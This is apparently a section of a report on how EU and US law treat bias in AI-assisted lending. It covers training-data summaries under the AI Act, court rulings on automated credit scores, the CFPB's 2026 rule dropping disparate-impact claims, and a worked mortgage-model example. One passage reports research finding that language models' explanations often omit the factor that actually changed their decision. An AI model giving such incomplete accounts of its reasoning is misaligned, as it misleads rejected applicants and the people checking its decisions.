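The AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to publish a summary of the content they used for training, from pre-training to post-training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says the summary could help companies building on a model to assess how diverse its data is and to prevent discrimination.

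In the template, providers list the main public datasets and describe their other sources. For scraped text, they must list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken, or a smaller share if they are small companies. The Manila shopkeeper's site would almost certainly be too small to appear. Providers only have to give the overall size of the data as one of three very broad ranges, and they don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources.

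Model providers must describe how they remove illegal content, but the Commission protects their exact curation methods as trade secrets. A bank could therefore learn from a training data summary roughly where the text came from, but not whose writing the filters removed.

The duty to publish a summary of training content has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). The EU's AI Office could not start enforcing the duty until 2 August 2026, so practice may have improved since then. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

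### What European borrowers can already demand

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice give borrowers rights that don't depend on the AI Act. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a lender had refused a woman in Germany a loan after SCHUFA, a credit bureau, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Data-protection law allows such decisions only in limited circumstances, such as with the person's explicit consent, and requires safeguards.

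The ruling closed a gap in which the lender couldn't explain the score and the bureau wasn't required to. The same reasoning might apply to a language model's recommendation if loan officers nearly always follow it, but the court was considering a numerical score.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit inadequate. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessment had used her data. A complex formula would not be enough. A company might instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to what a paired test measures. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

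These rights help an individual challenge her own result. They don't entitle her to compare approval rates across groups, so she could receive an accurate explanation and still not learn that the model rejects people from her neighbourhood unusually often.

### The CFPB's new reading of US credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds including race, sex, age and religion. The CFPB implements it through Regulation B. Since 1977, that regulation had recognised an "effects test", which allowed claims of disparate impact. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April and effective from 21 July, removed the test and stated that the Act does not provide for it.

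The change matters for training-data bias because such bias can be unintentional. A bank can fine-tune a model on unfair decisions without knowing they are unfair. Under the new rule, a neutral criterion that works as a proxy for a protected characteristic is unlawful only if the lender designed or applied it to intentionally advantage or disadvantage people because of that characteristic.

The CFPB's main argument is that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, and that this phrase does not refer to an action's effects (KPMG, 2026). The agency also pointed out that the Supreme Court has never held that every anti-discrimination law allows disparate-impact claims, according to the law firm Winthrop & Weinstine.

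*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), gives the opposing view. NCLC is an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs in a suit against the rule. It points to congressional reports from the 1970s that endorsed the effects test for credit, and notes that regulators accepted the test for nearly 50 years while Congress amended the Act without removing it. It also relies on *Inclusive Communities* (2015), in which the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

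The comparison with housing law supports NCLC's position less strongly than the historical evidence does. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court relied heavily on the words "otherwise make unavailable", which refer to the result of an action, and the credit statute has no such phrase. The congressional reports addressed credit directly, but how much they count depends on how willing a judge is to look beyond the statute's text.

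Judges will decide what the Act means, and since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling they don't have to defer to an agency's interpretation. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* calls it unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB. The agency received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, and Husch Blackwell reports that most opposed it.

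At least two suits had challenged the rule by the end of October 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C., in May, arguing that the rule conflicts with the Act and that the CFPB didn't follow the required procedures. It did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October.

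The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which offer loans to disadvantaged groups. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for them. Such programmes could have produced repayment records for people lenders usually refuse, so the restriction may leave larger gaps in future training data.

### What US lenders still have to do

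Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reminds lenders that disparate treatment and the intentional use of proxies remain illegal, and warns that other laws may still make them liable for disparate impact. A lender that put applicants' race in a prompt and followed GPT-4 Turbo's recommendations would risk a disparate-treatment claim, because the race label changed the outcome. A claim would be harder to prove if the model reacted only to names and the lender didn't know.

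Regulation B also requires lenders to give rejected applicants the specific main reasons for the decision. Saying that the applicant failed an internal standard or scored too low isn't enough. A bare "Other", the reason Mistral 7B gave so often in Agarwal and colleagues' test, would not meet this requirement. A more specific reason could still be false. Arcuschin and colleagues found that language models' explanations often leave out the detail that changed the decision, so a lender shouldn't simply copy one into a rejection letter.

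The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, home-equity loans and home-improvement loans, but generally not car loans, credit cards or student loans. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Inclusive Communities* still allows disparate-impact claims under the Act. The US housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but an agency can't overturn the Court's interpretation of a statute.

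For those loans, borrowers depend more on state law. NCLC reports that every state except Mississippi has a credit-discrimination statute, but not all of them clearly cover disparate impact. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may violate state law. A national lender could therefore use the same model on identical car-loan applications in two states and be liable in only one.

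### A settlement over a model's training data

Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, in July 2025. The case concerned a predictive underwriting model, not a generative one, but the state alleged several faults that can affect both.

The attorney general alleged that Earnest had trained its model on arbitrary, discretionary decisions by its staff. The model also used the average default rate at an applicant's college, so a graduate with a good income could lose points because former students of the same college had defaulted. The state alleged that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The state also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, had automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, and had given some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons.

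In a settlement, Earnest agreed to set up written policies and testing for its AI models. The settlement shows that a regulator can investigate where a model's labels came from without a statute like Article 10, but no court decided whether Earnest broke the law or how the law applied to its training data.

### Bank supervision and generative AI

The OCC, which regulates US national banks, also issued guidance with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC on 17 April 2026. *Model Risk Management* covers how banks develop, test and monitor models, including those they buy from vendors, but excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

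The guidance covers only part of the hybrid systems that Tripathy and Buckmann describe. It applies to a conventional credit model but not to the language model that extracts facts for it from an applicant's documents. A bank could validate the credit model carefully and still overlook bias in those facts. Banks must still comply with discrimination law when they use generative AI, even though the guidance excludes it.

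The guidance is not binding even for conventional models, and the OCC says it won't criticise banks for failing to follow it. The agencies also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. In April they said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. Cooley reports that the OCC has separately removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair-lending examinations.

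### What judges are told about biased data

In England and Wales, the October 2025 version of *Artificial Intelligence (AI): Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* warns judges that a language model's answers will inevitably reflect errors and biases in its training data. It refers them to the Equal Treatment Bench Book, a handbook on treating people fairly in court, and reminds them that they are personally responsible for anything issued in their name.

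Judges would find the warning easier to follow if the court service ran paired tests on its tools and told them which kinds of case produced gaps in the results.

In the US, Wisconsin's Supreme Court took a similar approach to COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. *State v. Loomis* (2016) allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores but not to treat them as decisive. It also required written cautions with each score, including a warning that some studies had questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rated minority offenders as high-risk.

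### One model under several laws

Suppose a bank fine-tunes a language model on its officers' past mortgage decisions. It deletes race from the files but keeps the addresses. The model approves 75% of applicants from mostly white areas and 60% of those from mostly minority areas, though nobody at the bank intended the difference.

| Law | What the case would depend on |
|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as the CFPB reads it | Whether the bank used addresses in order to disadvantage a protected group |
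| US Fair Housing Act | Whether the model's use of addresses caused the gap, whether the bank had a valid business reason, and whether a less harmful method would have worked |
| US state law | Whether the state allows disparate-impact claims over credit |
| EU law on racial discrimination | Whether the bank treated people differently because of ethnicity, or can justify a neutral practice that put an ethnic group at a disadvantage |
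| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Whether the provider examined the data for bias and took appropriate measures |

Under the CFPB's reading, the bank would probably win, since a gap alone doesn't prove intent. Its position would weaken if emails showed that staff had kept the addresses because they wanted fewer minority borrowers.

The outcome of a Fair Housing Act case could depend on the bank's own tests. If the bank retrains the model without addresses, and the gap falls from 15 points to six while the model predicts repayment just as well, the bank would struggle to justify using addresses. If the gap stays at 15 points because applicants from the two kinds of area have different debts and incomes, the bank would have a much stronger defence.

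EU law has dealt with a similar use of neighbourhoods. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters about six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, too high for customers to read easily. The Court of Justice held that a practice aimed at a whole district could be ethnic discrimination, and that even a shopkeeper there who was not Roma could complain. On that reasoning, a bank could not defend its model just by saying that the model had no data on ethnicity, but it could still try to show that using addresses was justified and necessary.

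An applicant would find it hard to start any of these cases because she sees only her own refusal. Public HMDA data would help with a US mortgage, although it doesn't include credit scores. For most other consumer loans, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about race, so both the applicant and the bank may lack the data needed to measure the gap.
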